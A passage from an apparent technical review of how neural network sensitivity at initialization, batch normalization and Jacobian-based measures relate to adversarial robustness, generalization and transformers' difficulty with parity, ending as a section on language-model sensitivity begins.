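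Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same square-root law holds for deep ReLU networks with He initialization, almost regardless of architecture. These networks all have $\chi=1$, and the Euclidean norm of each score's gradient does not depend on $d$. The extra vulnerability therefore appears only in the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the dual norm for a per-pixel budget, and not in $\chi$ or the Euclidean norm.

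To test whether the effect survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and the larger images were easier to attack. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size.

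Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, and a network could undo the enlargement by averaging the copies. A per-pixel attack would then be no more effective than on the original image. Ordinary training did not produce a network that does this. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent weakened the dependence of vulnerability on image size and eventually removed it, but clean accuracy had begun to fall by then.

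This is the best evidence that a property of the untrained network can predict later fragility. But it compares input sizes rather than initial variances, and input size remains part of the architecture throughout training. The test also used artificially enlarged images. With real high-resolution photographs, vulnerability depended on size in much the same way, but adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on shrunken copies.

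Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training continued, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap grew with $\sqrt d$. They suggest that networks may tend to return to their initial gradient properties outside the training set, but they did not test this by changing the initialization.

### What training overwrites

In the same experiments, continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but it severely reduced robustness. A network can therefore be fairly robust at one point in training and fragile later, so any forecast from its starting weights also needs to account for how long it will be trained.

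Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured gradients after training, in convolutional networks of one architecture trained with several penalties and forms of adversarial training. The average norm of the loss gradient predicted the success of attacks almost perfectly, whichever method produced the network. No comparable result exists for gradients measured before training. The loss gradient may predict attacks so well partly because it reflects the margin as well as the Jacobian. With two classes, it equals the gradient of the lead multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.0067 when the lead is 5.

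Training can also erase differences between networks' initial exponents. In the networks of Storm and colleagues, the exponents ended near zero for all three initial variances. If this is typical, the initial exponent can affect later robustness only by influencing other properties of the trained network, such as the direction of its weights or the size of its margins.

Very wide networks might be an exception because, in *lazy training*, their weights change so little relative to their starting size that the network stays close to its initial state. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied fully connected ReLU networks in this regime. They derived upper bounds on the output's average response to small random perturbations under common initializations. With He initialization, the bound grows polynomially with depth. With LeCun initialization, whose variance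 is half as large, it shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1/2}$ per layer, and they conclude that depth helps robustness.

The mean-field formulas give a simpler explanation. LeCun initialization has $\sigma_w^2=1$ and therefore $\chi=\tfrac12$ in a ReLU network, so perturbations shrink by exactly that factor. Without biases, this shrinkage again only rescales the scores, so it does not make the classifier harder to fool at initialization.

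Zhu and colleagues tested networks of 2 to 10 layers on MNIST and found that, as predicted, the response rose with depth under He initialization and fell under LeCun initialization. But their measure uses random perturbations and ignores the margin, and they did not match the networks by accuracy. The results show that initialization can affect the size of a trained network's response, but they do not show that it affects how large a perturbation an attacker needs.

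*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) addresses attacks more directly. It derives an upper bound that links the adversarial robustness of graph neural networks, which process data such as social networks or molecules, to their initial weights and the number of training epochs, and it extends the bound to other deep networks. This gives a reason to expect initialization to affect fragility, but a network's actual fragility may not follow the upper bound.

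### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the initial variance, trains the networks to equal accuracy and then attacks them, so the claim that initial chaos causes later fragility remains untested.

The experiment would take little compute. One could use tanh networks with 20 wide layers, a bias variance of 0.05 and no normalization. Weight variances of 1.4, 1.76 and 2.3 give $\chi\approx0.91$, 1 and 1.1, so at initialization the 20 layers multiply the length of a small perturbation by about 0.4, 1 or 2.6. All three should be trainable at this depth. Researchers would train many copies of each to the same clean accuracy and record the exponent and the margins before and after training. They would then use several strong attacks to find the smallest successful perturbation for each test image.

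If the smallest perturbations were the same for all three variances, the initial exponent would not predict fragility in this setting. If they differed, the measurements after training would show whether the final exponent, the margins or both also differed.

Bias-free ReLU networks would make a useful control. Changing their weight variance changes $\chi$ but not how they classify any input at initialization. Any later difference in robustness would have to come from the variance's effect on training, for example by changing how far each update moves the weights relative to their size. A similar difference in the tanh networks would then not be good evidence that initial chaos caused it.

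## Batch normalization as a test of the prediction

Batch normalization makes small perturbations grow with depth in networks with random weights, and researchers often train the same architecture with and without it. If sensitivity at initialization causes fragility after training, the networks with batch normalization should be easier to attack. They usually are, but the size and pattern of the effect do not fit the theory that perturbation growth with depth causes the fragility.

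### Why it amplifies perturbations

In an ordinary random network, one can choose the weight variance so that the stretch factor $\chi$ equals 1. Batch normalization removes this option because it cancels any change in the scale of the weights. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) proved that gradients in wide, fully connected networks with batch normalization grow exponentially with depth. The proof covers every activation function for which deep layers make all pairs of images in a batch equally correlated. In simulations, these included ReLU and tanh.

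For ReLU and large batches, a short calculation gives the rate. The numbers entering a ReLU have mean 0 and variance 1. The ReLU sets half of them to zero, which halves the squared length of a perturbation. Its outputs have a mean square of 1/2, but $1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$ of this comes from their positive mean, which all images share. The next normalization subtracts the shared part and rescales the remaining 0.341 to 1, perturbation included:

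$$\chi=\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2\pi}}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx1.467.$$

The length of a perturbation therefore grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer, or about 14,000 over 50 layers. As in a chaotic tanh network, the state stays the same size, so the decision boundaries move closer to the inputs. Perturbations grow faster with smaller batches. Yang and colleagues' formula gives a $\chi$ of 1.48 for a batch of 128 images and 1.70 for a batch of ten.

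After a single training step, however, the weights had grown exponentially with depth and the gradients had become much more even. The theory also leaves out residual connections. At inference, a batch normalization layer applies a fixed scale and shift, which can be merged into a linear layer just before it. Any extra fragility must then come from the learned weights.

### Networks with and without it

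Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared trained networks on five image datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with batch normalization. The attacks take 20 or 100 gradient steps, with a limit on how much each pixel can change. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five predictions.

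| Dataset and network | Clean images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8-layer VGG | 92.6 → 94.5 | 83.6 → 78.1 | 27.1 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | 87.9 → 88.7 | 79 → 73 | 52.9 → 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer WideResNet | 94.6 → 95.9 | 69 → 58 | 20.3 → 14.9 |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | 90.4 → 91.5 | 60.7 → 65.4 | 32.8 → 22.0 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 98.0 → 97.9 | 93.0 → 76.6 | 66.7 → 22.9 |

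VGG is a convolutional network without residual connections. The WideResNet labelled "without" still has one normalization layer. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes, normalization lowered the 8-layer VGG's accuracy under attack by 15 points.

Gradient masking cannot explain the accuracy lost to noise, because noise does not use gradients. For the attacks, Galloway and colleagues tried to rule out masking by testing ImageNet networks on images crafted to fool a different network. The results are ambiguous, because each set of images worked best on networks of the same kind as the one it was crafted on. Images crafted on an unnormalized network left 13-layer networks with 37.8% accuracy without batch normalization and 42.9% with it. For images crafted on a normalized network, accuracy was 58.2% without batch normalization and 45.0% with it.

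The losses do not follow depth as the theory predicts. The MNIST network lost 44 points with one normalized layer, for which the theory gives a growth factor of only 1.21. On CIFAR-10, VGG networks lost 15 points from normalization at 8 layers, 10 at 11 and 12 at 13. Normalized networks with 16 and 19 layers were about as robust as the one with 13. Larger batches should make networks less sensitive, but on MNIST they made normalized networks less robust. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the learning rate rose with batch size.

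These results are evidence against growth with depth as the main cause, but a single trained layer can still amplify strongly if its slope is steep. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting the largest singular values of convolutional layers may help little if the batch normalization layers remain unrestricted. Removing the batch normalization layers made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images.

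### Worst-case growth

A later theory concerns the worst case instead of the average. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of a batch-normalized network can grow exponentially with depth, even if the activations are linear and the weight matrices preserve length.

The proof compares two nearly identical batches. In one, the images' feature vectors are linearly dependent, for example because two images are the same, and no layer can undo this dependence. In the other, the vectors are barely independent, but suitably chosen weights and normalization push them into clearly different directions. The outputs of the two batches end up a fixed distance apart, however close the batches were. With a suitable final layer, an exponentially small perturbation therefore changes the network's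 answer.

Such pairs are rare. In a test with random nearby pairs, even the 95th percentile of the growth ratio barely changed with depth. The theorem also relies on dividing by the current batch's statistics, which a deployed classifier does not do.

Soleymani and colleagues tested a related prediction on a normalized 56-layer residual network. They treated each CIFAR-10 image as a matrix and found that changing only its singular values did much less damage than pixel noise of the same total size. But the theorem is about a matrix with one row per image in the batch, not a single image. To attribute the difference to normalization, they would also need to run the same test on unnormalized networks, because those may show the same difference.

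### Weight decay and input size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that networks become more vulnerable as images get larger. Galloway and colleagues suspected that batch normalization had influenced this result and tested it on enlarged MNIST images. The table shows accuracy under attack for the network with two hidden layers:

| Image width in pixels | Neither | Batch norm | Weight decay | Both |
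|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

The proposed remedy is to replace batch normalization with weight decay, but weight decay does most to keep robustness from falling as image size increases. Robustness still falls with image size when neither is used, and it barely changes with size when both are. Batch normalization lowers accuracy by about 22 points at either size.

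Weight decay helps because large weights produce large scores even for images close to the decision boundary, so moving the boundary farther from them does little to reduce the training loss. When the weights are smaller, moving the boundary reduces the loss more. Galloway and colleagues had to more than double the penalty when image width increased from 56 to 84. The link between input size and fragility is therefore not inevitable, but removing batch normalization does not eliminate it.

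### Useful features that are easy to disturb

A rival explanation locates the fragility in the data. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that help to identify the class but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, restate their definitions. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so under the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

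$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0,\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label, but stops doing so when an attacker perturbs the input. Suppose a feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and an attacker can shift it by 0.2. It still agrees with the label by 0.8 on average, so it is robust. If the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, the same shift makes the feature point to the wrong class on average. Robustness therefore depends on how far apart the classes are compared with how far the attacker can shift the feature. Amplifying the feature doesn't change this, just as with rescaling a classifier's scores, because it multiplies both distances by the same factor.

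A network that relies on such features has small margins relative to its gradients. The margin-to-gradient ratio can therefore detect the weakness, but it does not show whether the features or the layers cause it.

Benz and colleagues argue that normalization makes non-robust features easier to learn. Their clearest evidence comes from CIFAR-10 images altered so that only an adversarial perturbation links each image to its label. An 18-layer residual network without normalization never did better than chance on these images, but one with normalization began to learn after about 25 epochs.

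They then built images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. The normalized network first classified the images by their robust features, with an accuracy of about 80%, and later switched mostly to the non-robust ones. The unnormalized network relied on the robust features throughout. This experiment shows that normalization changes which features a network relies on, beyond any effect it may have of making difficult tasks easier to learn.

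Benz and colleagues also tested layer, group and instance normalization, which compute their statistics from one image at a time. Batch normalization and these three alternatives each lowered accuracy under attack in all seven combinations of network and dataset. For a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 29.2% without normalization to between 6.4% and 10.8% with it.

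Benz and colleagues' results for ordinary image damage are harder to interpret. Normalized networks coped worse with noise but better with fog and changes in contrast. They conclude that normalized networks rely less on robust features, which fog and contrast changes disturb. But instance normalization divides by each image's spread, so it may cancel changes in contrast.

### Mismatched batch statistics

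Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, propose a third explanation, that the stored averages come from clean training images while attacked images have different statistics. When they replaced the stored averages with those of the attacked batch and left the trained weights unchanged, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 23.1% to 46.6% for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and from 4.4% to 19.0% for an 18-layer one on ImageNet. For a 16-layer VGG, it rose only from 53.7% to 57.6%.

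The weights stayed the same, so a change in learned features cannot explain these gains. The comparison is fair only if the attack targets the modified network. Mismatched averages also cannot explain why layer normalization makes networks more fragile, because layer normalization stores no averages.

The mismatch probably matters more in adversarial training. Xie and Yuille (2019) found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that batch normalization can keep a network from becoming strongly robust when it trains on a mix of clean and attacked images. Training only on attacked images solved the problem, as did using separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images.

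Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the normalization layers altogether and rescaled the weights instead. They trained 50-layer residual networks on a mixture of clean and attacked ImageNet images:

| | With batch normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 59.3% | 74.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 13.6% | 22.5% |
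| AutoAttack, fast version | 6.2% | 9.4% |

AutoAttack combines several attacks, and this version uses two. In a smaller network, removing batch normalization increased the average margin between class probabilities from 0.32 to 0.47 and reduced the change in those probabilities under attack by 39%. Because the margin grew and sensitivity fell, the experiment does not show which change made the network more robust.

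When Benz and colleagues trained only on attacked CIFAR-10 images, batch normalization made no difference to robustness. The large gain on ImageNet therefore probably comes from the mixture of clean and attacked images.

### Which explanation fits

The explanations differ most clearly on layer normalization. In a wide random ReLU network, layer normalization does not subtract the part of the signal that all images share, so it rescales a mean square of 1/2 rather than 0.341, and the growth factor is exactly 1. The growth-with-depth explanation therefore predicts no harm from layer normalization, but Benz and colleagues found harm in every network they tested.

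| Observation | Growth with depth | Non-robust features | Mismatched statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normalized layer causes a large loss | does not fit | compatible | compatible |
| The loss does not increase with depth | does not fit | compatible | compatible |
| Layer normalization also causes a loss | does not fit | predicted | does not fit |
| No loss after training only on attacked images | compatible | predicted | predicted |
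| Normalization helps networks learn from perturbations alone | no prediction | predicted | no prediction |
| Using the attacked batch's statistics helps | no prediction | no prediction | predicted |

The non-robust features explanation fits the most observations, partly because it makes few predictions about the size of the effect. Mismatched statistics may add to the effect. Strong amplification in the trained layers also remains possible, because none of these studies compares the Jacobians and score margins of matched trained networks with and without normalization.

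Training both kinds of network on images from which most non-robust features have been removed, then attacking them, would separate the explanations better. If normalization amplifies perturbations regardless of the data, the normalized network should still be more fragile. Benz and colleagues trained networks on such images and found that the loss gradient kept nearly the same direction when they added noise to an image. This fits the feature explanation, but it does not show how large the gradient is.

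The other experiment would keep batch normalization in every network and vary only the initial gradient growth. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is possible. With random orthogonal weights and linear activations, gradients stay bounded at any depth if the images in a batch are linearly independent. A modified activation function gave similar results in some nonlinear networks. One could train these networks and versions with exploding gradients to the same clean accuracy, at depths where both can learn, and then compare their robustness to attack. If they were equally robust, the initial explosion would not be what makes batch-normalized networks fragile.

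## Whether sensitivity predicts generalization

The usual measure of how well a network generalizes is the *generalization gap*, which *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) defines as the difference in performance between the training set and an unseen test set. Both sets normally come from the same source, such as one collection of photographs split at random. A network with a small gap can still fail under *distribution shift*, for example on photographs taken with another camera or in fog. Most of the evidence on sensitivity concerns the gap or ordinary test performance, so it has little bearing on such failures.

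### The Jacobian near the training data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained 335,671 fully connected networks on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks had 2 to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, with five activation functions, five optimizers and four scales of starting weights. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 covers 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly, so their generalization gap equals their test error. They measured sensitivity as the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the input, averaged over the test images. Networks with larger norms had larger generalization gaps.

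The norm depends strongly on where in the input space one measures it. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network 128 times on MNIST digits and measured the norm along closed curves. It dropped sharply near each digit on a curve through three training digits, but stayed about the same along random curves far from any digit.

They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. The gap and the norm were both smaller with

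- true labels instead of random ones
- shifted and flipped copies of the training images
- ReLU instead of HardSigmoid, an activation function that levels off at both ends
- small batches instead of the whole training set at each step.

These controlled changes to the training affect more than sensitivity. A network that memorizes random labels needs a steep function to separate similar images whose labels differ by chance. It also cannot predict the labels of new images, however steep or flat its function is. The training setting could therefore change both sensitivity and generalization without one affecting the other.

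### How softmax brings in confidence

Part of the correlation comes from softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $g$ its lead in score over the other class. Then

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,\nabla g .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the network's confidence, is the flattening of probabilities described earlier:

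| Probability of correct class | Answer | Cross-entropy loss | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | right | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | right | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | tie | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | wrong | 6.9 | 0.001 |

Novak and colleagues derive similar bounds for more classes by assuming that the score gradients vary little between classes and images. Under that assumption, the norm at an image mostly reflects how unsure the network is, so it cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. Their measurements on single test images fit this. The network misclassified most of the images with the largest norms, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

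The norm averaged over a test set is therefore large for a network that is unsure about many images. Such a network probably makes more mistakes, so the norm can help predict the generalization gap, but average confidence might predict it equally well without any derivatives. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the scores before softmax predicted test performance less well.

They also counted how often units switched between linear pieces along curves through the input space. Switches were also rarer near the training digits, and confidence does not explain this because the count does not involve softmax. But the count did not predict the generalization gap across networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

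### Sensitivity to noise and test loss

In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) trained convolutional networks, including VGG and residual networks, on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until the training loss was almost zero. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every input value, averaged the resulting changes in the ten class scores, and computed the variance $S$ of that average over the test images and the noise. They compared $S$ with the cross-entropy loss on test images, not with the gap between training and test accuracy. The logarithm of $S$ and the logarithm of the test loss had a correlation of 0.97.

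Forouzesh and colleagues explain the link in four steps:

1. Replace the cross-entropy loss with the square root of half the mean squared error of the probabilities. This relies on $-\ln p\approx1-p$.
2. Split the squared error into bias (the error of the average prediction over many trained networks), variance (how much the networks differ from one another) and errors in the labels. Ignore the label errors, and ignore the bias because the training loss is near zero.
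3. Relate the variance to $S$. A ReLU network without biases computes $f(x)=J(x)\,x$, so the same matrix multiplies the image and the noise. If the weights are random, have mean zero and are independent of the image, it amplifies both equally on average.
4. Replace softmax with its linear approximation at equal scores.

For $K$ classes, with $\sigma_x^2$ the mean square of the input values and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ that of the noise, the result is

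$$L\approx\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2K}\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,S}.$$

Quadrupling $S$ should therefore double the test loss $L$. Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximations crude. The third step suits untrained networks better than trained ones, whose weights depend on the images. The first step fails for confident mistakes. At $p=0.001$, the loss is 6.9, but the approximation gives 0.999.

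The scale of the scores offers a simpler explanation. The loss from a confident mistake is roughly the wrong class's lead over the correct one. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes that loss ten times larger and $S$ a hundred times larger, which gives the same square-root relation without changing the number of mistakes. Results on MNIST support this explanation. *Calibration* here divides the scores by a constant so that the network's confidence better matches its accuracy:

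| Correlation between | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and test loss | 0.958 | 0.841 |
| Sensitivity and error rate | −0.757 | 0.087 |

Before calibration, the more sensitive networks made fewer mistakes, even though their test loss was higher. After calibration, sensitivity was almost unrelated to the error rate.

Another problem is that $S$ averages the score changes over the classes. Subtracting the mean score first, as recommended earlier, would make $S$ zero without changing the predictions or loss. The measure can work only because the shift common to all the scores tends to be large when the differences between them are large.

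Forouzesh and colleagues also disagree with Novak and colleagues about softmax. In VGG and residual networks with up to 87% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, omitting softmax raised the correlation with test loss from 0.381 to 0.648 for noise sensitivity, and from 0.116 to 0.414 for the Jacobian norm. The results may differ because the two studies used different outcomes. Unlike the error rate, test loss depends on the scale of the scores, which the raw scores preserve.

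### Predicting test loss before training

Forouzesh and colleagues found that $S$ in untrained networks also tracked the test loss after training. This required starting weights from a standard normal distribution, whose variance is 1 regardless of the layer's width, and no dropout, max-pooling or batch normalization. For $D$ inputs and $M$ hidden layers of $H$ ReLU units, the initial sensitivity is then

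$$S=\frac{D}{K}\left(\frac H2\right)^{M}\sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

This formula depends on the hidden layers only through their width and number. For example, four layers of 500 units and five layers of 165 give almost the same value, since $250^4\approx3.9\times10^9$ and $82.5^5\approx3.8\times10^9$. These two networks also had the same sensitivity and test loss after training.

The experiment's starting weights are far larger than usual. With 500 units per layer, the stretch factor $\chi$ of mean-field theory is 250. He initialization reduces it to 1, which makes $S$ the same for every hidden width, so $S$ can't predict differences between widths. The experiment therefore does not show that sensitivity can be used to choose among networks with standard starting weights.

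Batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights, so the oversized weights may also explain why it sharply reduced both $S$ and the test loss in these experiments. In the attack studies described earlier, however, batch normalization usually made classifiers more fragile, so a change that improves test loss can also make attacks easier.

### Claims about the edge of chaos

Other researchers argue that networks generalize best near the edge of chaos. *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* tests this by turning an image classifier into a system that can run indefinitely. It sets aside the output layer, gives the last hidden layer as many values as the image, and feeds that layer's output back into the network hundreds of times. The network counts as chaotic if two nearly identical images lead to states that remain apart.

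A small network trained on Fashion-MNIST began in the ordered phase and later became chaotic. Its test loss was lowest at epoch 7, when the Jacobian's Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt N$, with $N$ the number of input values, was close to 1, the predicted threshold between the two phases. As training continued, the test loss rose and the normalized norm moved further from the threshold. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Larger residual and densely connected networks started out chaotic and moved towards the threshold as their accuracy improved.

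These correlations were observed over the course of training. In the smaller networks, both overfitting and the Jacobian norm increased over the epochs, so the best epoch would have an intermediate norm even if overfitting and the norm were unrelated. The match with the threshold is also less meaningful than it seems, because rescaling the last two layers, as described earlier, can halve the Jacobian of the part that runs repeatedly without changing the classifier's answers, and this can move that part from chaos to order.

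In one comparison that comes closer to an intervention, a 40-layer densely connected network remained chaotic throughout training, but adding weight decay and dropout brought it to the edge of chaos and reduced its generalization gap. Both are standard remedies for overfitting, so they may have reduced the gap independently of the change in phase.

*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* measures the largest exponent over a single pass through each of 80 ImageNet classifiers. Models with exponents closer to zero were more accurate on ordinary test images. In regressions that controlled for 21 architecture families, the exponent and a measure of how much activity grows through the network explained 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for the numbers of parameters and modules. But all 80 exponents were positive, so these results don't show whether accuracy peaks at zero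 or would keep rising as the exponent became negative.

For models with two published sets of weights, the newer training recipes raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points, and the largest singular value usually fell. This comparison holds the architecture fixed, but the recipes changed several things at once, including label smoothing, which discourages extreme scores. With 1,000 classes and a typical smoothing level of 0.1, the training loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by about 9, and a larger gap increases the loss. The singular value could have fallen just because the scores became smaller.

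### Changing the exponent directly

The same paper also reports experiments that change the exponent directly. A network with two hidden layers was trained on MNIST with the exponent penalty mentioned earlier, using targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Ordinary training produced positive exponents. The penalty improved test accuracy for all four initialization methods, and accuracy was highest with an exponent near zero and a moderate penalty. This is better evidence than the correlations, but it comes from a small network on an easy dataset. The baseline used cross-entropy alone, so an ordinary penalty on the Jacobian might have helped as much.

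In another experiment, networks learned 2,000 two-class ImageNet problems one after another. With ordinary training, accuracy on new problems declined and the exponents rose. The penalty largely prevented both. This experiment measured the ability to keep learning rather than the gap between training and test performance.

A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) adjusted the weights after every training step with a rule that strengthens the inputs of inactive units and weakens those of active ones. Without training on a task, the rule brought the exponent close to zero whether it started above or below. During training on MNIST, larger adjustments also kept the exponent closer to zero but reduced test accuracy. The networks trained without the rule were the most accurate, and their exponents drifted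 well above zero.

A zero exponent therefore does not guarantee good performance, and a positive one does not necessarily harm it. Vock and Meisel attribute the loss of accuracy to the two kinds of update tending to move the weights in opposing directions. More generally, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that forcing a measure towards a target can make optimization harder, so a bad result does not prove that the measure is irrelevant.

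### Large comparisons of generalization measures

Jiang and colleagues tested 40 proposed predictors of the generalization gap on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied seven training settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained every network to the same cross-entropy loss. A simple correlation across such a collection can be misleading. In their collection, a measure that captured depth perfectly but was random among networks of equal depth would have a rank correlation of 0.362 with the gap, but only 0.11 when they varied one setting at a time and averaged the correlations.

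Networks with a larger product of the layers' largest singular values tended to have smaller generalization gaps, the reverse of what the theory behind the measure suggests. Because this product can greatly overstate the sensitivity of the whole network, the result is not evidence against the Jacobian itself, which was not among the families of measures tested. The best predictors included *sharpness*, which describes how much the loss rises when the weights, rather than the input, change.

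Jiang and colleagues also criticize comparisons that mix true and random labels, because random labels change the dataset artificially. They note that Novak and colleagues examined only correlations. The paired contrasts in Novak and colleagues' study address part of this criticism, but the overall correlation between norm and gap still combines changes in many settings.

A measure can also do well on average but fail consistently in particular cases. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore judged 24 measures by their worst results. The paper checked whether each measure correctly predicted which network had the larger generalization gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one kind of change in the training settings. "Robust" here means reliable across training settings,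 not resistant to attacks or shifted data.

This is a demanding standard, and a measure that fails it may still be useful for a narrower purpose. Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth. Anyone using the Jacobian to choose an architecture should therefore test it on changes in architecture, rather than rely on a correlation across networks that differ in many ways.

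### Shifted data and tasks that need high sensitivity

None of these studies compares a network's sensitivity with its performance on shifted data. A useful test would be whether, among networks with equal accuracy on ordinary test images, the more sensitive ones lose more accuracy on images from another source. The result may depend on the type of shift, since the normalized networks described earlier did worse with noise but better with fog.

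Low sensitivity helps only when similar inputs usually have the same correct answer. Novak and colleagues expect this of natural images, but warn against assuming it for tasks such as weather forecasting. An extreme counterexample is *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, because flipping any single bit changes the answer.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why transformers struggle with this task. They use *average sensitivity*, which for a yes-or-no function is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings. For functions with other outputs, it adds up the squared changes in the output instead, scaled to match. The values for strings of 100 bits are:

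| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity | 100 |
| Whether most bits are ones | about 8 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 |
| Mean of the bits | 0.01 |

A transformer's attention layers combine tokens by weighted averaging. If the weights are spread over $n$ bits, each bit contributes only about $1/n$ to the result. Layer normalization can make such a small difference large again by dividing by a small spread, as in the examples of nearly constant tokens. Hahn and Rofin prove that

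$$C\,\mathbb{E}[B^2]\;\ge\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{h}{n},$$

where $B$ bounds the amplification from all the normalization layers, $C$ grows with the size of the weights, and $h$ is the number of attention heads per layer. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, so longer strings require larger weights or more amplification. For the other three functions, it does not grow.

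This amplification is fragile, because a small change to the weights can increase the spread and remove most of the amplification. For a wide transformer that computes parity, Hahn and Rofin prove that a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by a mean square of nearly 1 or more on sufficiently long strings. Since the correct outputs are 1 and −1, that is as bad as always answering 0. Networks that compute parity therefore occupy tiny, isolated regions in the space of possible weights, which helps explain why training rarely finds them. This sensitivity also explains a failure under distribution shift, because a network whose weights are slightly off from an exact solution may work on short strings and fail on longer ones.

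The theorem concerns very long inputs and transformers in which every token can attend to every other, which most language models don't allow. Experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits showed the same pattern. Networks trained on parity became more sensitive to changes in their weights as the strings grew longer, while networks trained on the other functions showed little increase.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, labeled by random yes-or-no functions. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, especially with fewer training examples. No method can predict the missing values of a random function, so this experiment shows a bias toward low sensitivity but doesn't measure how much that bias hurts performance on real tasks.

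Parity becomes much easier if the network writes down intermediate results. It can record the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so that each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. The whole task is as sensitive to its input as before, but no single step has to be. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, networks that worked this way remained insensitive to small weight changes even on strings of about 300 bits.

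## Measuring sensitivity in language models

In a *forward pass*, a language model carries the text through its layers to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, it repeatedly adds the predicted token to the text and runs another forward pass. A small change can grow through the layers of a single pass but shrink over successive passes, or the reverse.

### Growth through layers and growth through text

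The *depth exponent* is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent defined earlier, measured from the embeddings to the residual stream after the last layer. In text generation, time is the number of tokens written and the state is the whole text so far, which grows with each token. A *generation exponent* would be the average rate per token at which two slightly different runs separate.

As in classifiers, whether a perturbation changes a language model's output depends as much on the margin, the gap between the top two scores, as on amplification. With *greedy decoding*, the model always writes the token with the highest score. If a perturbation grows a thousandfold in the forward pass and narrows the margin by 0.5, a model with a margin of 2 still writes the same token. With a margin of 0.3, it writes a different one, and every later prediction then starts from a different text. A model that shrinks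 perturbations can also switch tokens if the top two are almost tied.

### What to perturb

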